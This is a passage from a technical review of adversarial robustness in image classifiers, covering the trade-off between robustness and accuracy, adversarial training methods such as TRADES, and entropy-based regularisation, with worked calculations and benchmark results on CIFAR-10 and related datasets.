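When they trained honestly, the same pattern appeared on the training images and disappeared on the test images. The attack here is ten-step PGD with ε = 0.031:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Attacked, training images | Attacked, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
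| TRADES | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |
| TRADES with dropout | 96.6% | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% |

An adversarially trained network resists attack on more than nine in ten of its training images, but on fewer than half of new ones. Its success on the training set may be evidence that these photographs can be labelled both robustly and accurately, but it isn't proof, because a large network can memorise its training images even if there is no general rule to learn.

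Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. It improved TRADES's accuracy under attack but barely changed its clean accuracy, which stayed nine points below that of ordinary training. Dropout helped more on SVHN, where TRADES's accuracy under attack rose from 54.4 to 62.4 percent and its clean accuracy reached 94.1 percent, compared with 96.7 percent for ordinary training with dropout.

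### Too few examples

A gap of this kind between training and test images usually means that the network needs more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robustness can need far more data than accuracy does, even when a classifier with both exists. Their task has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and inputs drawn from

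x ~ N(yθ*, σ²I)

so that each of the d features has its own mean, which changes sign with the label, plus independent noise of standard deviation σ.

Take 10,000 features, each with mean y and noise of standard deviation 5, and let the attacker move every feature by 0.5. A simple way to learn is to multiply each training input by its label, average the results, and use the averages as the weights of a linear classifier. With the true means as weights, this classifier would be almost perfect with or without an attack. With weights learned from a few examples, it does roughly as follows:

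| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | about 30% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99% |

The weights learned from one example are mostly noise. This does little harm on a clean input, because the errors have random signs and cancel across 10,000 features. An attacker prevents this cancellation by pushing each feature against the sign of its weight, so every weight that is too large in either direction makes the attack stronger.

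With sixteen times as many features and twice the noise, one example would still be enough for clean accuracy, but robustness would take about four times as many examples as before. In general, the number of examples needed for robustness grows with the square root of the number of features (*Kernels, Data & Physics*, 2023), and no learning method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and an ImageNet photograph has many more, but pixels are not independent features, so the formula doesn't give the number of images needed.

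The theorem explains why robust accuracy is low, but not why clean accuracy falls. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for that. In its toy problem, the correct output rises in steps. Ordinary training fits a nearly straight line through a few training points, and this line is close to correct everywhere. Adversarial training must also keep the output flat around each training point, so it fits a more complicated curve, which goes wrong wherever training points are missing. The difference in clean error shrinks as the training set grows, and with points on every step, the adversarially trained curve would be the better fit.

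Their remedy, robust self-training, needs extra images but no extra labels. An ordinary network, trained on the labelled images, predicts labels for a large unlabelled collection. A second network then trains adversarially on both sets. This works because the ordinary network is already accurate on clean images, and the second network mainly needs more images on which to learn stable predictions. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the method removes the trade-off for linear regression, reaching the best possible robust error without raising the clean error.

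This doesn't contradict the trade-off that Javanmard and colleagues found in linear regression with infinite data. Raghunathan and colleagues assume that the true weights make no errors even under attack, so only the shortage of data causes the trade-off in their problem. On CIFAR-10, robust self-training with unlabelled images lowered both clean and robust error compared with adversarial training, whatever the number of labelled images. That is a weaker result than matching the clean accuracy of ordinary training. A version that Yang and colleagues restricted to labelled images did no better than TRADES.

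### Networks that are too simple

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, puts the blame on the limited range of functions that a model can express. He constructs a task in which simple classifiers can be accurate or robust but not both, while a more complex classifier can be both. For linear classifiers on this task, he proves that

robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

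for some γ > 0. If γ were 1/2, for example, a linear classifier with 1 percent clean error would have at least 90 percent robust error. The limit that Tsipras and colleagues proved for their own task is different in kind, because it applies to every classifier, however complex.

Results on MNIST fit Nakkiran's explanation. Yang and colleagues trained a small and a larger network with a strong TRADES penalty and ε = 0.1. The small network had 97.5 percent clean accuracy, compared with 99.2 percent after ordinary training. The larger network lost no clean accuracy, with 99.6 percent under TRADES and 99.5 percent after ordinary training. It was also more accurate under attack than the small network, at 98.7 percent compared with 93.7 percent.

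Capacity can't be the main problem on CIFAR-10 for networks of the size researchers now use. They already fit more than 90 percent of the attacked training images, and the network that was also trained on the test set fitted nearly all of the attacked test images. A larger network may still help by generalising better.

### A mistaken target

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, object to the goal of adversarial training itself. Write p(y|x) for the true probability of each label given the input, and q(y|x) for the network's output. The usual objective compares the network's output at the perturbed input x′ with the true probabilities at the original input x:

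usual robust loss: E( max over x′ of KL( p(y|x) ‖ q(y|x′) ) )

This asks for the same output throughout the perturbation set, even where the true probabilities change. Suppose a picture is a cat with probability 0.9, and a slightly blurred version of it is a cat with probability 0.6. A network that reports exactly these values is as accurate as any network can be, yet it pays a penalty of 0.23 at the blurred picture. The true probabilities are therefore not the best answer under the usual loss. Pang and colleagues propose a loss they call SCORE, which compares both at the same point:

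SCORE: E( max over x′ of KL( p(y|x′) ‖ q(y|x′) ) )

The true probabilities now have a loss of zero, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. The predicted class should still be the same throughout the perturbation set, but the confidence may vary.

Nobody knows p(y|x′) for a photograph, so Pang and colleagues can't minimise SCORE directly. They prove that if a proper distance replaces the KL divergence, the usual loss differs from SCORE by at most a constant C, which measures how much the true probabilities change within the perturbation set. One can then train on the usual loss, but pushing it below C makes the outputs too smooth and raises SCORE again. Pang and colleagues suggest this is one reason long adversarial training overfits. Training with proper distances worked badly, so in practice they use the squared difference between the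 two sets of probabilities.

Using the squared difference in TRADES on a small network raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5 to 83.5 percent, while accuracy under AutoAttack went from 49.1 to 49.4 percent. With a larger network and a million synthetic training images, Pang and colleagues reported 88.6 percent clean accuracy and 61.0 percent under AutoAttack, compared with 86.0 and 60.7 percent for an earlier method. Much of this second gain came from lowering the weight on the TRADES penalty from 6 to 3. With the squared difference already in place, that raised clean accuracy from 86.6 to 88.6 percent and left robust accuracy unchanged at about 61 percent.

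The proposal also fits poorly with the argument from distance. If every image within ε of a cat is certainly a cat, the true probabilities don't change within the perturbation set, so C is zero and SCORE is the same as the usual loss. The redefinition can help only to the extent that small perturbations make an image truly more ambiguous. Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off remains in practice, and attribute it to limited data.

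### What happens as the perturbation shrinks

In October 2026, Morris, Murray and Stinson, in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (2026), calculated how far adversarial training can move a decision boundary when nothing restricts the shape of the classifier. They consider two classes whose data overlap. The most accurate classifier, known as the Bayes classifier, picks whichever class is more likely at each point. Let A_0 be the region where it answers "class 1", and A_ε the corresponding region for a classifier that minimises the error under attack. They measure the gap between these regions by the Hausdorff distance, which is the furthest that any point of one region lies from the other. Within any bounded part of the space,

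distance(A_ε, A_0) ≤ C₁ · ε if the boundary of A_0 is smooth

distance(A_ε, A_0) ≤ C₀ · √ε if it may have corners

The two rates follow from roughly comparing the robustness gained with the accuracy lost. An attacker can flip the answer at every point within ε of the boundary, so a shorter boundary means fewer vulnerable points. In two dimensions, cutting off a corner of size h shortens the boundary by about h, which reduces the vulnerable area by about εh. It also gives the less likely label to an area of about h², where the class probabilities differ by about h, so accuracy falls by about h³. The gain exceeds the loss until h³ equals εh, which gives h = √ε. Along a smooth curve, shifting the boundary by h reduces the vulnerable area by about εh per unit of length and lowers accuracy by about h², so the shift stops at about ε.

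The robust classifier therefore approaches the most accurate one as ε goes to zero. The loss of clean accuracy should shrink faster than the distance between the two classifiers, because the points they label differently are almost equally likely to belong to either class. Kumano's two-feature example behaves this way.

The theorem's guarantee is much weaker at a fixed ε. The constants depend on the data, and for a smooth boundary C₁ is typically proportional to the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10, 3,072 dimensions times 8/255 is about 96, while the entire range of a pixel value is 1. Unless the remaining factor is below about 0.01, the bound doesn't restrict where the boundary can be. The result is therefore consistent with a large loss at the usual ε, and with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which doesn't cover very small perturbations.

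Morris and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for finite data, which needs on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, with C between 1.5 and 3. Applied literally to CIFAR-10, this formula gives a number with more than 6,900 digits. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, since real images are only a small part of all possible pixel combinations, but the theorem can't establish that. It also covers only two-class problems.

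### Finding the classifier from the available data

People who believe in the trade-off can accept that a robust and accurate classifier exists for every benchmark and still expect robustness to reduce accuracy in practice. Training uses only a finite sample, and many classifiers that fit the sample equally well behave differently on new images. Yang and colleagues concede that their proof does not show how to train a network to be both robust and accurate. Computation may also be an obstacle. They cite a problem constructed by Bubeck and colleagues in which an accurate classifier is easy to find, but one that is also robust takes far more computation to find.

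Some training images may even teach a network things that help only without an attack. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks got them wrong during training. They then trained networks on only the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest:

| Training images | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
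|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.5% | 61.6% | 39.6% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.6% | 19.9% | 8.7% |

For ordinary training the hard images are almost as useful as the easy ones, so their labels can't be mostly wrong. Adversarial training learns almost nothing from them, and the resulting network does worse than guessing under attack. Lee and colleagues conclude that the network memorises hard images because it finds no robust features in them. Removing the 10,000 hardest images from the full training set lowered clean accuracy from 87.2 to 84.7 percent and raised robust accuracy from 51.8 to 53.4 percent. This small trade-off fits the view that part of the accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on fragile features, but doesn't prove it, because a network with more data might find robust features in the same images.

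Their own method keeps the hard images but smooths their labels in proportion to difficulty, leaving the easiest image's label unchanged. Robust accuracy rose from 51.8 to 54.0 percent, whereas uniform smoothing of the same average strength reached only 52.0 percent. Clean accuracy stayed at about 87.1 percent, so the method recovered none of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. These experiments use the "adaptive auto attack" rather than AutoAttack, so the figures are not strictly comparable with others in this report.

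### How much better training recovers

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, attribute the loss to how adversarial training treats images close to the decision boundary. They identified training images whose predicted class an attack could change with less than a tenth of the usual ε. Weakening the perturbation on these images during training changed clean accuracy but barely affected robustness, while weakening it on all other images ruined robustness. Full-strength attacks on the boundary images therefore seem to complicate the decision boundary with little benefit to robustness.

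The method uses a weaker, fixed perturbation for those images and adds a consistency term. To compute this term, it makes two altered copies of an image, such as different crops, attacks each copy, and blends the attacked copies. The term trains the network to make its output for this blend match the same blend of its outputs for the two unattacked copies. This lets the network's internal response change gradually with the perturbation, provided the label stays the same.

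The gains are small. On a wide residual network, the method had 87.5 percent clean accuracy and 51.8 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. Ordinary adversarial training had 87.5 and 51.0 percent, and TRADES had 85.4 and 51.9 percent. Added to a stronger recent method on a smaller network, it reached 82.8 and 51.7 percent, about half a point and one point better than the best of eleven competitors. If poor handling of boundary images explained most of the trade-off, correcting it should have produced larger gains.

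Larger gains have come from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set can produce millions of new labelled images for adversarial training. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also use the same model while training the classifier. They give the classifier an attacked image and the diffusion model a slightly noisy copy of the original. They reward the classifier when its internal features, passed through a small additional network, resemble the diffusion model's. After training, the classifier runs without the diffusion model.

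| Network | Synthetic images | Feature alignment | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | none | no | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| Wide residual network | none | yes | 89.2% | 57.7% |
| Wide residual network, fewer layers | 20 million | no | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| Wide residual network, fewer layers | 20 million | yes | 93.2% | 67.9% |
| Vision transformer | 50 million | no | 94.4% | 71.3% |
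| Vision transformer | 50 million | yes | 95.1% | 72.0% |

Both accuracies rise down the table, so much of the loss seen in earlier experiments was avoidable. The improvement also refines the argument about sample size, because the diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier. Those photographs therefore contained more usable information than adversarial training had extracted. What the diffusion model learns also seems to matter. When Huang and colleagues replaced its features with those of a similar network trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy fell from 64.1 to 62.6 percent, below the result with no alignment.

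The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and all its competitive entries use adversarial training. In 2022, Pang and colleagues compared their results with leading entries. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on their list had 88.7 percent clean accuracy and 66.1 percent robust accuracy, and was trained with 100 million synthetic images. The vision transformer of Huang and colleagues improves on both figures, and its clean accuracy of 95.1 percent is close to the 95.3 percent that Zhang and colleagues measured for an ordinary wide residual network.

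That comparison favours the robust model, since the ordinary network had an older design and was trained without synthetic images. Ordinary networks with comparable advantages can exceed 95.3 percent. Robustness is also far from solved, because an attack with ε = 8/255 still reduces the transformer's accuracy by 23 points. At ε = 2/255, accuracy falls by only about three points, to 91.7 percent.

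Accuracy is lower on harder datasets. With a million synthetic images and feature alignment, the same wide residual network reaches 92.3 percent clean and 64.1 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but 69.9 and 36.3 percent on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many photographs per class. On ImageNet, with ε = 4/255, the best clean accuracy that Huang and colleagues report is 76.9 percent, with 55.5 percent under attack. A different network has clean accuracy half a point lower and robust accuracy one point higher.

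## The case for rewarding uncertain outputs

Adversarially trained networks resist attack far better on their training images than on new ones, which suggests that they overfit. Discouraging confident outputs is a common remedy for overfitting in ordinary training, and it needs hardly any extra computation because it changes only the loss. Several groups have therefore added it to adversarial training, hoping to raise both clean and robust accuracy.

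### Label smoothing and entropy maximisation

Label smoothing is the older of the two usual methods. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced it for ImageNet networks, to remove the incentive that cross-entropy gives a network to keep raising its confidence on images it already labels correctly. Label smoothing replaces the label with a target t that spreads a share γ of the probability equally over all K classes:

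t_k = 1 − γ + γ/K for the true class, and γ/K for every other class

With ten classes and γ = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. A finite gap between the logits now minimises the loss.

The same paper mentions negative entropy as an untested alternative. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, tested it under the name "confidence penalty". They took the idea from reinforcement learning, where a reward for entropy keeps a program from settling too early on one course of action. Their loss is the entropy maximisation loss:

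−ln p_y − λ · H(p)

The two methods are more alike than they look. Let u be the uniform distribution, which gives every class a probability of 1/K. The cross-entropy of p against the smoothed target splits into a part for the label and a part for u, and the part for u equals ln K + KL(u‖p). The entropy H(p) equals ln K − KL(p‖u). Leaving out the constants, the losses become

label smoothing: (1 − γ) · (−ln p_y) + γ · KL(u‖p)

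entropy maximisation: −ln p_y + λ · KL(p‖u)

Dividing the label smoothing loss by 1 − γ gives the ordinary loss plus a divergence with weight γ/(1 − γ). The only remaining difference is the direction of the divergence. (The label smoothing formula in Pereyra's paper has a minus sign before the divergence, but this must be a slip, since the text describes the divergence as added.)

The direction of the KL divergence matters most for very confident outputs. For the logits 2, 1, 0, KL(p‖u) is 0.27 and KL(u‖p) is 0.31. For the logits 20, 10, 0, KL(p‖u) is 1.10, about the maximum for three classes, while KL(u‖p) is 8.90 and keeps growing as the gaps between the logits widen. In *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020) prove that the label smoothing term becomes infinite when any probability is zero, whereas the confidence penalty is always finite. They see this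 as a drawback of label smoothing for language generation models, which should be able to give some words zero probability.

The gradients show the same difference. Entropy maximisation pushes the logit of class k upwards in proportion to

p_k · (−ln p_k − H(p))

and label smoothing pushes it upwards in proportion to 1/K − p_k. If a wrong class has a probability of one in a million, label smoothing still pushes its logit up at nearly full strength, while the push from entropy maximisation almost vanishes. An entropy reward therefore has little pull on an output that is already extremely confident.

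Meister and colleagues also construct a family of penalties that runs continuously from one method to the other. Once they had tuned each penalty's weight, all the penalties performed about equally well on translation and summarisation. At least for language, how strongly a penalty encourages uncertainty seems to matter more than its exact form.

### The confidence that the loss asks for

The loss determines how confident a perfectly trained network would be. Suppose an image's label is certain. Nothing in the loss distinguishes one wrong class from another, so the best output gives the true class some probability p and each wrong class the same probability q = (1 − p)/(K − 1). The entropy maximisation loss is then

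−ln p + λ · [ p ln p + (1 − p) ln q ]

and its derivative with respect to p is

−1/p + λ · ln(p/q)

Setting this to zero gives

ln(p/q) = 1/(λp)

The left side is the gap between the true class's logit and any other. The loss is convex, so there is only one solution. For ten classes it gives:

| Entropy weight λ | True class, p | Each wrong class, q | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.00005 | 10.0 |
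| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.036 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.058 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.074 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.087 | 0.9 |

Researchers have used weights from most of this range. Pereyra and colleagues found that 0.1 worked best on CIFAR-10, where it hardly limits confidence, and 1.0 on MNIST. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2020) used λ = 2 in their experiments with adversarial training. To compare this fairly with label smoothing on CIFAR-10, they set the smoothing parameter γ to 0.74, which gives the same targets of 0.33 for the true class and 0.074 for each of the others. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, λ = 2 leaves only about 0.17 for the true class.

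A network that reached this ideal would be badly underconfident. If it labelled 95 percent of images correctly while reporting a confidence of 0.33, its ECE would be 62 percent. The problem remains when labels are uncertain. With two classes, λ = 1 and an image that is a cat with probability 0.8, the loss is lowest when the model outputs 0.66 for "cat", which understates the true probability.

Temperature scaling can undo the loss of confidence caused by entropy regularisation. If the wrong classes are tied, dividing the logits by T = 0.29 widens a logit gap of 1.5 to the 5.1 needed for a confidence of 0.95. Without rescaling, a large entropy weight should make a well-trained network underconfident, but a small one might improve calibration because ordinary networks tend to be overconfident.

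Pereyra and colleagues also tried a version that penalises an output only when its entropy falls below a threshold Γ. With ten classes and Γ = 0.5, the penalty applies only when the true class's probability is above about 0.91, assuming the wrong classes are equally probable. This version trained faster but needed an extra setting, and the simpler loss did about as well in most of their experiments.

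The ideal output also fits poorly with one of their arguments. They point out that the probabilities of wrong classes are part of what a network has learned, so a network shown a BMW should give "Audi" a much higher probability than "carrot". The loss, however, is lowest when these two probabilities are equal. Any benefit must therefore come from the penalty's effect on training, since the output that minimises the loss contains less information about the image.

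### A smaller penalty for the same decisions

Low confidence alone doesn't make a network robust, since anyone can lower a finished network's confidence by raising the temperature. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, argue that high entropy helps by making the TRADES penalty easier to reduce. They add an entropy reward to TRADES:

−ln p_y + β · KL(p‖p′) − λ · H(p)

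where p is the output on the clean image, p′ the output on the attacked one, and β the weight of the TRADES penalty. (They also tried rewarding the entropy of p′, with similar results.) The KL version of TRADES matters here, since the cross-entropy version pushes entropy down with weight β, which would outweigh the reward at β = 6 and λ = 1.

Their argument is geometric. With two classes, a single number describes the output, namely the probability of the true class. Plotted against this number, the negative entropy −H is a U-shaped curve. It is lowest at 0.5, where its value is −0.69, rises to zero at both ends, and is steepest there. To find KL(p‖p′), draw the tangent to the curve at p′ and extend it to p. The divergence is the height of the curve above the tangent at that point. In symbols, with ψ = −H,

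KL(p‖p′) = ψ(p) − ψ(p′) − ψ′(p′) · (p − p′)

where ψ′(p′) is the slope of the curve at p′. Mathematicians call any distance built from a convex curve in this way a Bregman divergence. Wu and colleagues picture adversarial training as a process in which the clean and attacked outputs slide along the curve towards the label.

It can help to divide a large change in output into smaller steps, because the losses for the steps can add up to less than the loss for the whole change. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.1 on the attacked one. Ordinary adversarial training measures the distance from the label directly to the attacked output, which gives a loss of 2.30. TRADES with β = 1 adds the distance from the label to the clean output, 0.11, to the distance from the clean output to the attacked one, 1.76, for a total of 1.86. Wu and colleagues also propose adding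 an intermediate step, using an image from early in the attack. If the true class has a probability of 0.5 on that image, the total TRADES penalty falls from 1.76 to 0.88.

Moving both outputs towards the middle of the curve, where it is flatter, also reduces the penalty. If the clean and attacked outputs are 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty falls from 1.76 to 0.34. Wu and colleagues prove two theorems comparing two models that agree on the class of every point within ε of every image, where one model has at least as much entropy as the other at each point. If the clean output is right and the attacked output is wrong, the model with higher entropy never has the larger penalty. If both outputs are right or both are wrong, the same is true provided the attack changes the probability by the same amount in both models.

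The assumption that the models make the same decisions is meant to allow a fair comparison, since an untrained network also has high entropy. But it also gives both models the same clean accuracy and the same robust accuracy. In the example, both models label the clean image correctly and both are fooled by the attack, so the second is no more robust than the first, even though its penalty is five times smaller. Raising the temperature of a trained two-class model meets the conditions of the first theorem, so the theorem can be read as a warning that a network can reduce its TRADES penalty just by becoming less confident.

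The theorem also requires equal changes in output, which is restrictive. A fall from 0.95 to 0.85 has a penalty of 0.051, while an equal fall from 0.75 to 0.65 has a penalty of only 0.023, as expected. But a confident model whose output falls only from 0.99 to 0.98 has a penalty of 0.003, smaller than both, even though its entropy is lower.

With three classes, even the first theorem can fail. Suppose an attack changes model A's output from (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) to (0.49, 0.50, 0.01), and model B's from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Both models switch from predicting the first class to predicting the second. Model B has more entropy before and after the attack, but its penalty is 0.44, while model A's is 0.0002.

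The theorems therefore can't show that entropy makes networks more robust, so the case for the method rests on training results. At the same TRADES weight, β = 9, the penalty on CIFAR-10 training images was lower with the entropy reward than without it. The best weight for robustness also rose, from 9 without the reward to 21 with it. Wu and colleagues conclude that the reward makes the penalty easier to optimise. A simpler explanation is that softer outputs shrink the penalty and a larger weight makes up for it. That explanation doesn't account for any gain in robust accuracy, but the gain under AutoAttack was only about half a percentage point.

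### Margin and slope

A different explanation is based on how far an attacker has to move an image before the prediction changes. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, where they hoped to replace adversarial training with methods that need less computation. They credit Warde-Farley and Goodfellow with first observing, in 2016, that label smoothing can increase robustness.

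Suppose the logits change in a straight line as the image changes. Let z_y be the logit of the true class and z_j that of a rival. An attacker who can change every pixel value by ε will move each one in the direction that narrows the gap, which narrows it by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. The prediction changes when the gap reaches zero, so the smallest successful perturbation is

ε = (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁

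where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels and ‖·‖₁ the sum of absolute values. With a gap of 3 and a total slope of 300, the attacker needs ε = 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness steps. Resisting the usual 8 steps with the same gap would require a total slope below 96.

This formula shows why low confidence alone doesn't make a model robust. Dividing every logit by 2 reduces the gap from 3 to 1.5, but it also reduces the slope from 300 to 150, so the attacker still needs a perturbation of 0.01. An entropy reward that only scales down all the logits equally therefore leaves robustness unchanged. To improve robustness, it has to reduce the slope by a larger factor than the gap.

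Shafahi and colleagues expected adversarial training to widen the gap between logits, but on MNIST it narrowed the gap and reduced the slope even more. They then tried to get the same effect by shrinking the gap directly. Label smoothing alone made a network slightly less robust, because the fall in the gap outweighed the fall in the slope. Adding random noise to the training images as well made the slope fall much further. Their explanation is that label smoothing controls the network's behaviour only at the training images, and noise extends this control to nearby images.

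Jin and colleagues applied a similar argument to adversarial training with an entropy reward. They define the margin M as the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. A theorem by Tsuzuku and colleagues guarantees that a prediction stays correct under any perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to

M / (√2 · L)

where L is the network's Lipschitz constant, the most that its logits can change per unit of change in the input. Because L is hard to compute for a whole network, Jin and colleagues replaced it with a local measure. The Jacobian is the table of slopes of every logit with respect to every pixel, and its norm is the steepest rate at which the logits can change together at a given image. This substitution turns a guarantee into an estimate, since the slope may be different a short distance away.

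They therefore also measured non-linearity, the error in a straight-line prediction of how the logits change under attack, divided by the size of the predicted change. These are their averages for 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with λ = 2 where there is an entropy reward:

| | Ordinary | Ordinary with entropy | Adversarial | Adversarial with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 10.55 | 1.31 | 6.12 | 1.12 |
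| Jacobian norm | 72.3 | 3.4 | 10.7 | 0.84 |
| Ratio of margin to norm | 0.19 | 2.81 | 0.64 | 2.99 |
| Non-linearity | 4.4 | 52.5 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Accuracy under PGD, ℓ2 distance 0.5 | 0.3% | 16.6% | 59.1% | 61.4% |

The margins with the entropy reward are close to the ideal gap of 1.5 derived above, so the loss has roughly its intended effect on these networks. The reward also does more than rescale the logits, since in the adversarially trained network it divides the average margin by about 5 but the average norm by about 13.

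With an entropy reward, the ordinary network has almost as high a ratio as the adversarially trained one but is far less robust, which shows the weakness of the local measure. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary network's high non-linearity, meaning that its logits are nearly flat at the image but change rapidly a little further away. In this network, images with especially high non-linearity had large ratios but did not need larger perturbations to be misclassified. Adversarial training also adds constraints at the attacked images, which seems to keep the surface flat over a wider area. This agrees with what Shafahi and colleagues suggest about noise.

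The ratio still overstates the benefit. For the adversarially trained network, the entropy reward raises the average ratio from 0.64 to 2.99 but raises accuracy under this attack by only about two points. A minority of images with very small norms probably accounts for much of the rise in the ratio, because dividing the average margin by the average norm gives a much smaller increase, from 0.57 to 1.33.

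Even the networks with low non-linearity are far from linear. A value of 4.6 means that the error in the straight-line prediction is, on average, several times larger than the predicted change. The ratio is still good evidence of which images are more vulnerable within a single network, but weaker evidence of which network is more vulnerable. Its correlation with the size of the perturbation needed to fool the network was above 0.8 in both adversarially trained networks, compared with 0.48 in the ordinary network with an entropy reward.

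### Spreading probability over the wrong classes only

Entropy maximisation lowers confidence in the true class as a side effect of evening out the others. Chen, Liang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, proposed a loss in 2019 that avoids this. Complement entropy is the entropy of the wrong classes alone, after rescaling their probabilities so that they sum to 1:

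c_j = p_j / (1 − p_y) for every wrong class j

H(c) = −Σ_j c_j ln c_j

Rewarding complement entropy alone would not teach a classifier anything about the right answer. With three classes, the outputs (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) both have the highest possible complement entropy, even if the true class is the first. An earlier method combined this reward with cross-entropy by using them as separate objectives, and Chen and colleagues suspected that the two worked against each other. They multiply the reward by a power of the true class's probability instead:

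guided complement entropy loss = −(p_y)^α · H(c) / ln(K − 1)

Dividing by ln(K − 1) keeps the loss between −1 and 0 for any number of classes. The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, but the description and plots fit only this one. The factor (p_y)^α keeps the reward small while the network gives the true class a low probability, and increases it as that probability rises. In most of the paper's robustness experiments, α is 1/3.

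Unusually, this loss can be lower for a less confident output that splits the remaining probability evenly than for a nearly certain output that splits it unevenly. With α = 1/3 and the first class as the true one, the output (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) has a loss of −0.93, while (0.98, 0.019, 0.001) has a higher loss of −0.28. If the other classes stay tied, the loss keeps falling as p_y approaches 1 and the predictive entropy of the whole output approaches zero. The loss therefore sets no ceiling on confidence, and there is no reason to expect the underconfidence that entropy maximisation produces.

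Splitting the remaining probability evenly among the wrong classes could help against attacks, because an attacker needs to raise only one rival above the true class. If the true class has a probability of 0.8 and there are two rivals, its logit margin over the stronger rival is 1.4 when the remainder is split 0.19 and 0.01, and 2.1 when it is split equally. For a given confidence in the true class, an equal split gives the largest margin. But the ratio also depends on the slopes, and Chen and colleagues offer no argument that the slopes stay the same.

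Their adversarial training generates attacks with cross-entropy and uses the new loss only to update the weights. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.04 was 41.6 percent, compared with 41.5 percent when cross-entropy was used for both. This is a reason to doubt that evening out the probabilities of the wrong classes adds much once a network trains on attacked images.

### Entropy from perturbed weights

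A network may also become less confident even without an entropy term in its loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation perturbs the network's weights during training, much as adversarial training perturbs its inputs. At each step it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The aim is to find weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

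Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, argue that this method implicitly rewards entropy. Let p be the true class's probability with the original weights, p̃ its probability with the perturbed weights, and g the length of the gradient of the loss. If the loss doesn't curve downwards too strongly between the two sets of weights, then for training on one image at a time

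p̃ ≤ e^(−ρg/2) · p

With ρ = 0.2 and g = 1, for example, a probability of 0.9 falls to 0.81 or less. From this they derive

perturbed loss ≥ original loss − λ · h(p) + h(p̃)

where λ = (1 − p̃)/(1 − p) is at least 1, and h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of a two-way choice between the true class and all the others. Because h(p) has the larger weight, they read the right side as the ordinary loss with a reward for entropy.

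This step is weak because the formula gives only a lower bound on the perturbed loss, which training reduces. If p = 0.9 and p̃ = 0.8, the original loss is 0.11, the perturbed loss is 0.22, and the bound is −0.04, which is uninformative because cross-entropy is never negative. The bound is never higher than the original loss, and the perturbed loss is already at least as high as the original loss because p̃ is no larger than p. Reducing the perturbed loss therefore need not increase entropy.

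Their experiments support the claim better. As they increased ρ from 0.02 to 0.2, the entropy h(p) rose steadily in two networks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The calibration error on CIFAR-10 fell and then rose, as one would expect if too much entropy leads to underconfidence. However, unlike the predictive entropy, h(p) is highest when the true class has a probability of 0.5, whatever the number of classes, so rewarding it would raise a true-class probability of 0.33 instead of lowering it.

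Sharpness-aware minimisation can also make networks somewhat more robust without adversarial training. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, found that it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 3.4 to 25.4 percent at an ℓ2 distance of 32/255, well short of the 57.5 percent from adversarial training. They attribute the gain to greater reliance on robust features, based on a task with one strong feature and many weak ones, like that of Tsipras and colleagues. If so, a network could become both more robust and less confident without the lower confidence causing the robustness.

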